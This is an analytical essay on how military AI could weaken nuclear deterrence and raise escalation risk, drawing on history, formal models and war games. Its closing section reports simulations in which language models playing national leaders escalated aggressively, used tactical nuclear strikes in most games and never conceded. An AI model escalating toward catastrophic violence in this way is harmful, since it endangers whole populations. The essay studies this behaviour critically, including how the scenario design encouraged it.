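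An attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, because it cannot practise against all of a rival's submarines, and testing malicious software inside the rival's command network might look like the start of an attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. An overconfident government might, but it would risk losing its cities if the software, never tried in a nuclear war, was wrong.

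### Whether the trend favours the attacker

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, drew on expert workshops and concluded that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040. Geist has since stressed that AI can also help a country hide its nuclear forces, for instance by generating false signals. Lonergan cites him as one of the more cautious voices in the debate.

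In the most recent version of the pessimistic case, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. A state whose interceptors cost $10 million each is at a disadvantage against missiles that cost $1 million, but it would gain the advantage if AI let it build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford dense networks of satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

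Pimpale's own figures cast some doubt on that forecast. At two space-launch companies he examined, research and overheads made up roughly half to two thirds of spending. Even if AI eliminated both, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level, still well above a tenth. The rest goes to materials, components, engineering and manual work. Pimpale expects much of that to get cheaper too, since components are often expensive because of the research and testing behind them. He may be right, but the leader would also need years to build and launch everything, and rivals could see this happening and add decoys and missiles of their own.

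The two camps disagree less about small arsenals. Lieber and Press thought the most powerful countries could still protect their forces, while weaker ones would struggle. The evidence supports that distinction. An American strike on Russia would have to overcome silos, mobile missiles and submarines at the same time. North Korea has far fewer weapons and no proven missile submarine force, so improved tracking could endanger it much sooner. Lieber and Press also warned that further cuts could be destabilising. In the earlier example, reducing an arsenal from 100 launchers to 20 would lower the average number that survive a strike from five to one.

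### The attack on Russia's bombers

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 was a rare strike on part of a major power's nuclear forces, since some of the bombers there can carry nuclear weapons. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Independent analysts used satellite photographs to confirm the loss of around a dozen aircraft, which is close to the American estimate and far below Ukraine's claim.

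The attack showed that distance no longer protects aircraft parked in the open. AI seems to have had a supporting role. Ukraine's security service said that people piloted the drones and that software took over when some drones lost their signal.

Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers provided little evidence about whether a whole nuclear arsenal could survive a first strike. Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing to hit large aircraft at known airfields. It did not have to find a launcher in a forest or a submarine at sea, or hit every target before Russia could respond. After the attack, Russia still had most of its bombers, hundreds of land-based missiles and about a dozen missile submarines.

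Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones, although its published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that threaten its nuclear forces. A month earlier, India had struck Nur Khan, a Pakistani air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) counts the strike as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure and warns that AI-planned attacks of this kind could provoke nuclear retaliation. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons either. A future attacker might conclude from these cases that it can safely wear down a rival's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and then provoke nuclear retaliation with a larger attack.

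### What frightened governments do

A state that fears for its nuclear forces will try to protect them whether or not the danger is real. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect such states to turn to high-risk strategies. Another response is to build more weapons, as China is doing. It has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035, and many analysts think fear of American counterforce and missile defence is part of the reason.

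Other measures take effect within hours. A government can disperse its mobile missiles to make them harder to destroy, but the movement may look like preparation for an attack, and crews in the field are harder to supervise. It can plan to launch on warning, which saves its silo missiles only if the warning is genuine. It can also authorize officers to fire if the capital is destroyed, which protects against the loss of the leadership but increases the risk of a launch without orders.

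False alarms are the main danger of launching on warning. Suppose that on one day of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 200. Even if the system never misses a real attack, there is only about a one in six chance that an alarm is real. AI might reduce false alarms, but there has never been a large nuclear attack to train it on. Developers would have to use simulations, so nobody could be sure how often it would be wrong.

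On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system gave a false warning of five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He later said that an American first strike would have involved far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed these. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning. Some specialists doubt this, because his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation too. A government that feared losing its forces within minutes would find it harder to wait.

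The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, its sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Most accounts add that special rockets would then have broadcast the launch order to the remaining forces. Experts still disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

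Perimeter could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that their forces would retaliate even if they themselves were dead. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could have done little to deter the United States. A sensor error after a loss of communications could also have left a junior officer to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

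Horowitz thinks states that are confident they can retaliate take fewer risks with AI. That would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in nuclear systems, and why Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation especially attractive. Autocrats have a further reason to automate, since machines cannot disobey or join a coup. If Horowitz is right, a weak state becomes more likely to hand decisions to software as a leading rival gets better at tracking its missiles.

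### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others into giving way. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer takes no account of the consequences unless someone programs it to. In three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this makes automated threats more effective.

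Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

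| Participants | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, the perceived chance of nuclear use rose by about 12 points | Yes, strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Slightly, but the difference could be due to chance |
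| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

In the first experiment, each person read only one version, which said outright who would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that wording from the other two experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect. The members of Parliament read both versions, in random order, because there were so few of them.

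The politicians became less willing to defy an automated threat even though they found it no more believable, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an account of the study published in August, the researchers wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, a summary that leaves out the differences between the three groups.

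The experiments probably overstate how well such a threat would work in a real crisis. Participants knew that the system was on, and 42 to 47 per cent of the first group still supported defying Putin. A real government would also have to wonder whether he was bluffing or could still override the system. The public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, by about 13 points in the first experiment, though the members of Parliament saw no such difference. Fear of a mistaken launch might make a target more willing to give way, but the risk should also worry any leader thinking of building such a system.

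## Losing states and weapons of mass destruction

A state that is losing a conventional war may use its nuclear weapons even if they are safe from attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if autonomous weapons give one side a decisive conventional advantage, a nuclear-armed rival will have more reason to threaten or use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. They think swarms that are faster and better coordinated than forces under human control could widen military imbalances in Europe or Asia. The same reasoning applies to chemical and biological weapons.

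In a 2009 article in the Russian journal *Military Thought*, V. N. Gorbunov and S. A. Bogdanov predicted that robots might eventually be about as effective in battle as nuclear weapons. This suggests that some Russian strategists took the prospect seriously long before anyone had a working swarm. The article is weak evidence of how Russia would respond, since a government that believed the prediction might simply build its own robots.

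Horowitz and colleagues also consider the opposite outcome, in which weaker states catch up and rely less on nuclear weapons. This might happen because commercial companies drive most progress in AI and robotics, and robots have spread quickly so far. The danger therefore comes from a lead so large that the other side expects to lose.

A losing state might use weapons of mass destruction to force a halt to the fighting, or because it fears it will soon lose them. Its leader might gamble on them to save himself. The winning side might also accidentally damage the loser's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response.

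### Forcing a halt

*Preventing Escalation During Conventional Wars* (Lieber and Press, 2015) explains what a weak state could hope to gain by using nuclear weapons against a much stronger one. In its main example, American and South Korean troops are advancing into North Korea. North Korea attacks an American base and a city in Japan with nuclear weapons, and threatens to destroy half a dozen more Japanese cities unless the advance stops.

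The American president then has four options. Accepting a ceasefire would teach other weak states that nuclear threats work. A nuclear attack on North Korea's leaders could kill hundreds of thousands of civilians and spread fallout over South Korea and Japan, and it would not destroy the weapons North Korea had already dispersed. Continuing the conventional advance would leave Japan exposed to the threatened attacks. Trying to destroy the remaining nuclear weapons might work, but even a few that survived could destroy cities. Because every option is bad, North Korea might hope that the president would choose the ceasefire.

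The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this strategy asymmetric escalation. In *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, Talmadge (2021) points out that states have considered it mainly when an enemy army threatened to overrun important territory, usually their own. Israel, for instance, considered using nuclear weapons during the 1973 war. No army is likely to overrun China, so she thinks China would have a comparable motive only if it were losing a war over Taiwan.

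### Fear of losing the weapons

A state that is losing a conventional war also loses the radars, air defences and communications that protect its nuclear forces. In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) warns that a government might take interference with its nuclear command systems as a sign that a nuclear strike has begun, and launch its weapons rather than risk losing them.

A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them only if it thinks that a nuclear attack is coming anyway, or that the enemy will conquer the country once the missiles are gone. If it expects to negotiate a tolerable peace after losing them, it does better to let them go, since firing would bring retaliation. The motive to fire is therefore strongest when the government cannot tell how far the enemy intends to go.

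### A leader's gamble

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain why a leader might continue a war that his country would be better off ending. The public usually knows less than the leader about whether a war was a sensible decision, so it has to judge him by the result. Removing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless wars. But a leader whose war is going badly may then keep fighting, because ending the war would cost him his office, while the war might still turn in his favor if he continues.

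Lieber and Press extend Downs and Rocke's idea about prolonging a war to nuclear weapons. They point to what happened to leaders who fought the United States. Panama's Manuel Noriega went to prison, Iraq's Saddam Hussein was hanged, and Libyan rebels beat and shot Muammar Gaddafi. Even a limited defeat could be fatal for a leader if it led to a coup. Lieber and Press suggest that China's leaders might doubt whether their government could survive the humiliation of losing much of their navy and air force, even though nobody would be trying to conquer China.

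### Unintended escalation

*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992), a study of the military competition in Europe during the 1980s, argued that conventional operations could create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if neither side wanted a nuclear war. This can happen when bases, radars or communications serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Acton (2018) concluded that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such shared targets.

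*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) describes how this might happen in a war over Taiwan. Some Chinese missile bases support both nuclear and conventional units, and some launchers can reportedly fire either kind of warhead. China also uses the same transmitters to contact its attack submarines and its nuclear missile submarines. The United States would have good conventional reasons to attack all of these. It would also want to sink the attack submarines, which protect the missile submarines, and to destroy air defences that cover nuclear forces as well as conventional ones. Any one of these losses might not alarm China's leaders, but together they could look like preparation for a disarming strike. Talmadge argues that China might then see limited nuclear use as its "least-bad response".

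She still considers the absolute risk of Chinese nuclear use very low, though growing. Dennis Blair, who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, thinks she underestimates how reluctant both governments would be to use nuclear weapons. In his reply to one of her articles, Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he says her argument assumes an immediate, full-scale American air and missile assault. If the United States instead fought mainly at sea and around Taiwan, it would hit fewer of the shared targets.

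Autonomy could make such mistakes more likely. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon might strike part of a regional command system that also serves nuclear forces, or that autonomous cyber software might spread into nuclear networks. A human planner can keep a sensitive site off a target list only if someone knows what the site does. Software that chooses targets during a fast campaign may hit several such sites before anyone notices.

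### How good the odds must be

A simple calculation shows when a losing government might deliberately escalate. Suppose that conventional defeat would cost it 80, a halt on bearable terms 20, and catastrophe 100. These numbers are invented. Let h be the chance that escalation brings a halt, and assume that it otherwise brings catastrophe. Escalation is then the smaller expected loss when

20h + 100(1 − h) < 80, or h > 0.25

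The government would therefore escalate even if it thought failure was more than twice as likely as success. If the loss from conventional defeat were just 40, it would escalate only if it thought the chance of a halt was above 75 per cent.

| What the government or leader expects without escalation | Expected cost | Chance of a halt needed to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Certain defeat on harsh terms | 80 | Above 25% |
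| An even chance of harsh defeat or a bearable halt | 50 | Above 62.5% |
| Certain defeat on limited terms | 40 | Above 75% |
| Certain defeat, after which the leader expects execution | 95 | Above about 6% |

A lead in autonomous weapons that turned an even chance of defeat into a certainty would lower the threshold from 62.5 to 25 per cent. As in the earlier calculations, the lead need not be real if the threatened government believes in it. But if the stronger side also limited its demands, so that defeat cost 40 instead of 80, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent. A state that is sure to lose a little then has less reason to escalate than a state with an even chance of losing a lot. The risk of escalation therefore depends on the stronger side's demands as well as the size of its lead.

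The stronger side could also threaten heavier retaliation. If catastrophe meant a loss of 200 instead of 100, a government facing harsh defeat would need a 67 per cent chance of a halt to justify escalating. The Pentagon's 2014 defence review, which Horowitz and colleagues quote, said that American nuclear forces should convince adversaries that they cannot "escalate their way out of failed conventional aggression". But the threat of heavier retaliation may do little more to deter a leader who already expects to die, because most of the extra damage would fall on his country. Lieber and Press therefore doubt that punishment alone would restrain him.

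The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a tolerable way out can help keep a losing state from using nuclear weapons. *Threading the Needle* (2025) uses the crisis as an example of a nuclear power threatening a nuclear rival with conventional force. The United States blockaded Cuba and threatened air strikes and an invasion to get Soviet missiles removed. The Soviet Union could not match American conventional forces in the Caribbean, but a deal spared it a choice between humiliation and nuclear war. It withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

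Limited aims help only if the losing side believes in them, and the way the winning side fights may make them hard to believe. Lieber and Press point out that modern armed forces attack command posts and communications because this helps them win quickly. A leader whose bunker is under attack has little reason to trust a promise to leave him in power. Autonomous weapons that are good at finding command posts would make this problem worse.

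Limited aims also have drawbacks. They may leave a hostile government in power, and a state that expects to lose little if defeated may be more willing to start a war. A government that has suffered an invasion may reasonably decide that its enemy must lose more than limited aims would allow.

### NATO and Pakistan

During the Cold War, NATO expected that the armies of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could defeat its conventional forces in western Europe, at least at the level of spending its members would accept. It kept thousands of short-range nuclear weapons there and planned to use some of them if it began to lose. The Soviet Union never invaded, so nobody knows whether NATO's leaders would have carried out the plan, which might have destroyed much of the territory they meant to defend.

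After the Soviet Union collapsed, NATO became the stronger side and relied less on nuclear weapons, while Russia relied on them more. Lieber and Press see this reversal as evidence that conventional weakness leads states to plan for nuclear escalation. But they acknowledge that China is an exception, because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first even though they thought, when they wrote, that it would probably lose a major naval war with the United States.

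Pakistan has a stronger motive than China because most of its largest cities lie within about 100 miles of India. In the 2000s, Indian planners discussed rapid, limited advances across the border. In 2011, Pakistan tested a short-range missile that it said could carry a nuclear warhead, to convince India that even a small invasion could lead to nuclear war.

Pakistan has not yet had to decide whether to carry out this threat. In the Kargil war of 1999, it lost mountain positions that its troops had seized on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, but the Indian army did not cross that line. Indian ground forces did not invade in May 2025 either. The nuclear threat may have helped keep both conflicts limited. If so, it strengthened deterrence. The threat would become dangerous if an Indian government came to believe that it could win with autonomous weapons before Pakistan had time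 to respond.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 shows that governments sometimes take gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had been unable to win. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off the oil that Japan's navy and economy depended on. Japan had enough in reserve for perhaps two years.

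Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than their own. They hoped to seize the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia, then defend them until the United States grew tired and negotiated. Some doubted that this would work, but not fighting meant giving up most of what Japan had won in China. They considered that so unbearable that even a small chance of a tolerable peace seemed enough to justify war.

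Japan's decision differs from nuclear escalation. Japan was starting a war with the United States rather than escalating one it was losing, and it attacked with conventional weapons. It also had a peaceful way out, which its leaders refused to take.

Japan did have chemical and biological weapons, and used both in China, which could not retaliate with similar weapons. In 1942, President Roosevelt publicly threatened retaliation if Japan continued to use poison gas. Japan never used it on a large scale against American forces, even when it faced certain defeat in 1945. The government that had gambled on war in 1941 remained cautious about using weapons that its enemy could use in return.

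### Germany in 1945 and Iraq in 1991

Adolf Hitler is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a doomed leader will use every weapon he has. Germany had secretly produced thousands of tonnes of nerve agents, which its enemies did not have. By early 1945 it was plainly losing, and Hitler expected to die. Some senior Nazis wanted to use the nerve agents, but Germany never did.

Germany held back its nerve agents partly because it overestimated the Allies. In 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, so Germany didn't know it had a lead. The Allies also had large stocks of older poison gases and bombers that could reach almost any German city, so their retaliation would have been terrible even without nerve agents. By 1945, Germany had lost most of the aircraft it would have needed for a large attack. Some officials, including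 the armaments minister Albert Speer, also later claimed to have resisted using gas.

In the calculation, a leader who expects execution escalates if he sees even a 6 per cent chance that doing so will halt the fighting. But the Allies had demanded unconditional surrender and were advancing from both east and west, so using gas had almost no chance of producing a ceasefire. A leader in the same position might think a nuclear weapon had a better chance. Germany's restraint is therefore only weak evidence that a nuclear-armed state would also hold back.

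Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population before an American-led coalition attacked it in January 1991. It also had biological weapons. It used neither against the coalition, although its army was collapsing.

Fear of retaliation was probably one reason Iraq did not use weapons of mass destruction in the 1991 Gulf War. A week before the war, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, of severe consequences if Iraq used them. Aziz and other officials later said they had feared a nuclear response. But threats of punishment did not always deter Iraq. President George H. W. Bush had also warned it not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops still set fire to more than 600 wells.

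Saddam Hussein also had much more to lose by escalating than Hitler did. The coalition's declared aim was to free Kuwait, and Bush stopped the ground war after 100 hours, leaving Saddam in power. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had authority to fire chemical and biological missiles if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. If they told the truth, Saddam was keeping these weapons for a threat to his survival, which supports the idea that the coalition's limited aims helped deter him from using them. When American forces invaded to overthrow him in 2003, he no longer had such weapons.

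### Russia in autumn 2022

Russia came closer than any of these states to the situation Horowitz and colleagues describe, because it had a large nuclear arsenal and was losing ground in a conventional war. In September 2022, Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in a few days. President Putin called up 300,000 reservists, announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and threatened to use every means available to defend Russian territory. American officials said Russian commanders had discussed when they might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence at one point put the chance that Russia would use one at about 50 per cent.

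In November, Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson without using a nuclear weapon, although it had just claimed to annex the surrounding region. The retreat was embarrassing but bearable. Most of the troops escaped across the Dnipro river, the new recruits helped to stabilise the front, and Ukraine was in no position to march on Moscow. President Biden had written in May that the United States would not try to remove Putin from power.

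Other pressures made nuclear use less attractive. The United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats. It is impossible to say which of these reasons mattered most, or how seriously Putin considered an attack. Russia's nuclear threats may still have helped him, since fear of escalation was one reason Western governments delayed or restricted some weapons for Ukraine.

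No state has yet used nuclear weapons to escape conventional defeat, but no nuclear-armed government has faced conquest with its weapons still intact. Losing Kherson did not threaten Russia's survival, and losing in Vietnam did not threaten that of the United States. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what North Korea or Pakistan would do if an enemy army, helped by autonomous weapons, were approaching the capital.

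### Whether planners have already allowed for this

A sceptic might object that nuclear planners have long planned for the possibility of conventional defeat, and that autonomous weapons would only be another possible cause, like tanks, aircraft and precision missiles. On this view, a state with nuclear weapons would keep them ready, its rival would know this, and deterrence would work much as before.

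Plans such as NATO's and Pakistan's provide for using nuclear weapons in case of conventional defeat. If a rival's lead in autonomous weapons makes defeat more likely, those plans are also more likely to apply, even if nobody changes them. Suppose that two rivals have a 2 per cent chance of war in a given year, that the weaker one has a 20 per cent chance of facing disastrous defeat if war comes, and that it would then use nuclear weapons half the time. The yearly risk of nuclear use is 0.2 per cent. If the rival's lead raised the chance of facing disastrous defeat to 60 per cent, the yearly risk would triple to 0.6 per cent.

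Planners have also been slow to recognise the danger of unintended escalation. According to the Luxembourg Forum's *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon did not acknowledge until 2019, in its annual report on Chinese military power, that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could accidentally weaken the country's control of its nuclear forces.

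A better defence of the objection is that the danger of escalation might make war less likely. In the sum above, the risk would not rise if the stronger side became so cautious that the chance of war fell by two thirds. In the formal model of *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the possibility of a conventional war turning nuclear makes fighting worse for everyone, so a defender can sometimes deter a challenger with smaller conventional forces. This effect depends on the stronger side taking the danger seriously. A government that trusts its AI to win before the other side can react, or to find all of the other side's missiles, would be less cautious than the model assumes.

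### States without nuclear weapons

A state that cannot match a rival's military AI may seek nuclear weapons. The basic technology dates from the 1940s, and a small arsenal does not become useless when a rival improves its software. Pakistan began its weapons programme in early 1972, weeks after it lost a war with India in which East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh. India's first nuclear test in 1974 gave Pakistan another reason to continue. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Indian general Krishnaswamy Sundarji reportedly said that the lesson of the war was never to fight the United States without nuclear weapons.

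Most states have not followed this advice. The United States has had enormous conventional advantages since 1991, but North Korea is the only new nuclear power to have emerged mainly in opposition to the United States. A nuclear programme takes years, brings sanctions and may provoke a preventive attack before it succeeds. Many weaker states can rely on an ally's nuclear weapons instead. Chemical and biological weapons are easier to acquire, but treaties ban them and they are much less reliable deterrents. Iraq had both, and the coalition still attacked it in 1991.

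Ukraine shows how military AI could either increase or reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and has since used cheap drones to help hold off a much larger army. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that if other small states can do the same, they will have less need for nuclear weapons. But in October 2024, President Zelensky said that Ukraine's security required either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance such as NATO. He then clarified that Ukraine was seeking NATO membership, not building nuclear weapons. A state that fell far behind in AI and had no prospect of joining an alliance would find it harder to forgo them.

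## What war games and experiments show

No two major powers have fought a war in which both used autonomous weapons, so researchers cannot use a real case to test whether believing in a military lead can weaken deterrence. Formal models show what governments would do if they held certain beliefs, and history shows how they behaved with other weapons. In war games and experiments, researchers put people or language models in a simulated version of the situation and record what they choose.

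### What a game can establish

In 2002 the American armed forces held a large exercise called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sank 16 American warships with missiles and swarms of small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side then won. The sinkings exposed a form of attack that planners had underrated, but the American win revealed little about how a real battle would go because it depended on those restrictions.

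Games about autonomous weapons have the same limitation. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues ran two games in which small ground units fought with remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. They adapted a commercial tabletop game and changed its combat statistics to suit the new vehicles. Such a game can show how players would use the vehicles, but not how well the vehicles would fight, because the designers had to assume their performance.

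A single game cannot show what caused its outcome, because that requires a comparison. Suppose eight teams face the same crisis, except that four lose a drone and four lose a crewed aircraft, and only the four that lost a crewed aircraft retaliate. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that the four teams that retaliated were exactly those four. So even a few teams can provide real evidence if the difference between the two groups is large. But the players know that nobody will die, and few of them have ever held the kind of office they are playing.

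### Both sides with autonomous weapons

The RAND war game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) came closest to the situation that worries Altmann and Sauer. It was set in a future conflict in which both sides had widely fielded autonomous systems. Players made their systems more or less autonomous to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation.

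This game only weakly supports the idea of a flash war. There was no matching game in which people controlled every weapon, so nobody can tell whether the same players would have escalated anyway. The players also had to imagine how the machines would behave, and someone who has read about flash wars may well imagine one. Wong and colleagues recommended games on more scenarios.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

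*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared how national security professionals responded in a simulated crisis when the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and checked the results with a survey experiment. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, no team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

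President Trump's decision not to bomb Iran over a lost drone in 2019 fits this result. But the games began after the aircraft had gone down, so they tested how a state responds to a loss, not whether it would have sent the aircraft. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) also draws on other evidence and concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Drones could therefore raise or lower the total risk of war, as in the earlier calculation about incidents with and without crews.

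The aircraft in these games were also remotely piloted. A government that loses an autonomous drone may care just as little about the machine, but may be less sure what the drone was doing when the enemy fired on it.

### Players who believe they have an advantage

The best human evidence on secret advantages comes from a war game about cyber weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players respond to a simulated crisis between nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable.

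Fear of being vulnerable did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons, although it did encourage some to automate their nuclear forces or hand launch authority to subordinates. Confidence was more dangerous, because teams that trusted their own cyber weapon tended to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. If the same holds for military AI, the leading side's temptation to attack is a more immediate danger than the lagging side's fear, which does harm more slowly by making accidents more likely. However, a cyber weapon that might disable a launch order is only roughly comparable to a lead in autonomous weapons, and most of the players had never had to make such a decision in real life.

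In 2025, RAND researchers asked people to advise the US government in an imagined crisis over the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). That response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes.

The argument about perceived advantage predicts this result. But the participants already held their beliefs, and people who favour aggressive policies may also be more likely to believe that the first mover wins. To separate the effect of that belief from the effect of existing policy preferences, the organisers would have had to randomly choose which participants received a briefing that described a first-mover advantage.

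### The first simulations with language models

Researchers have also asked language models to play national leaders. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios that the reason is that armed forces already use such models to advise people, although "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). According to Axios, the American military used Anthropic's model Claude during the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

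Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let five models run invented countries. All five escalated in some way, often in ways that were hard to predict. Some entered arms races, and some used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

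Both studies used models now several generations old, so they are better evidence of how the field began than of how current systems would behave.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run for up to 40.

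| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Deliberate choices of all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 1 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

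GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than any other model's between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was usually restrained, and it lost every game against another model even though it had the larger nuclear force. Its opponents had learned that it would not use its weapons, so its retaliation was not credible. With a deadline, it escalated sharply as defeat approached and won most of its games. This resembles a losing government that gambles because it expects nothing better from waiting.

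### Whether the design explains the escalation

The scenarios put strong pressure on the models. According to the instructions in one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In terms of Schelling's game, this makes the loss from waiting enormous and the loss from striking small. Intelligence reports in the same prompt also rated an enemy attack very likely. A calm human who believed all this would strike too. In another scenario, the leader was told that defeat meant prison or execution and that all options "must be considered".

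The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one early. The game hid the point values from the models but showed them how the territory changed after each turn.

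A concession lost ground under the same rule, which makes it less surprising that no model made one. The game also lacked the main reason that rivals settle, which in Fearon's argument is that war destroys something both sides could otherwise divide. Fighting in Payne's game wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended only on territory. Whatever one side gained the other lost, so there was no bargaining range.

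*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, focuses on a rule that Payne added to simulate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more violent. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the game ended before the model could explain the mistake.

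The critique is right about these accidents, which Payne acknowledges in his paper, but they do not explain the rest of the escalation. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in one of those two games and a final warning before an attack on cities in the other.

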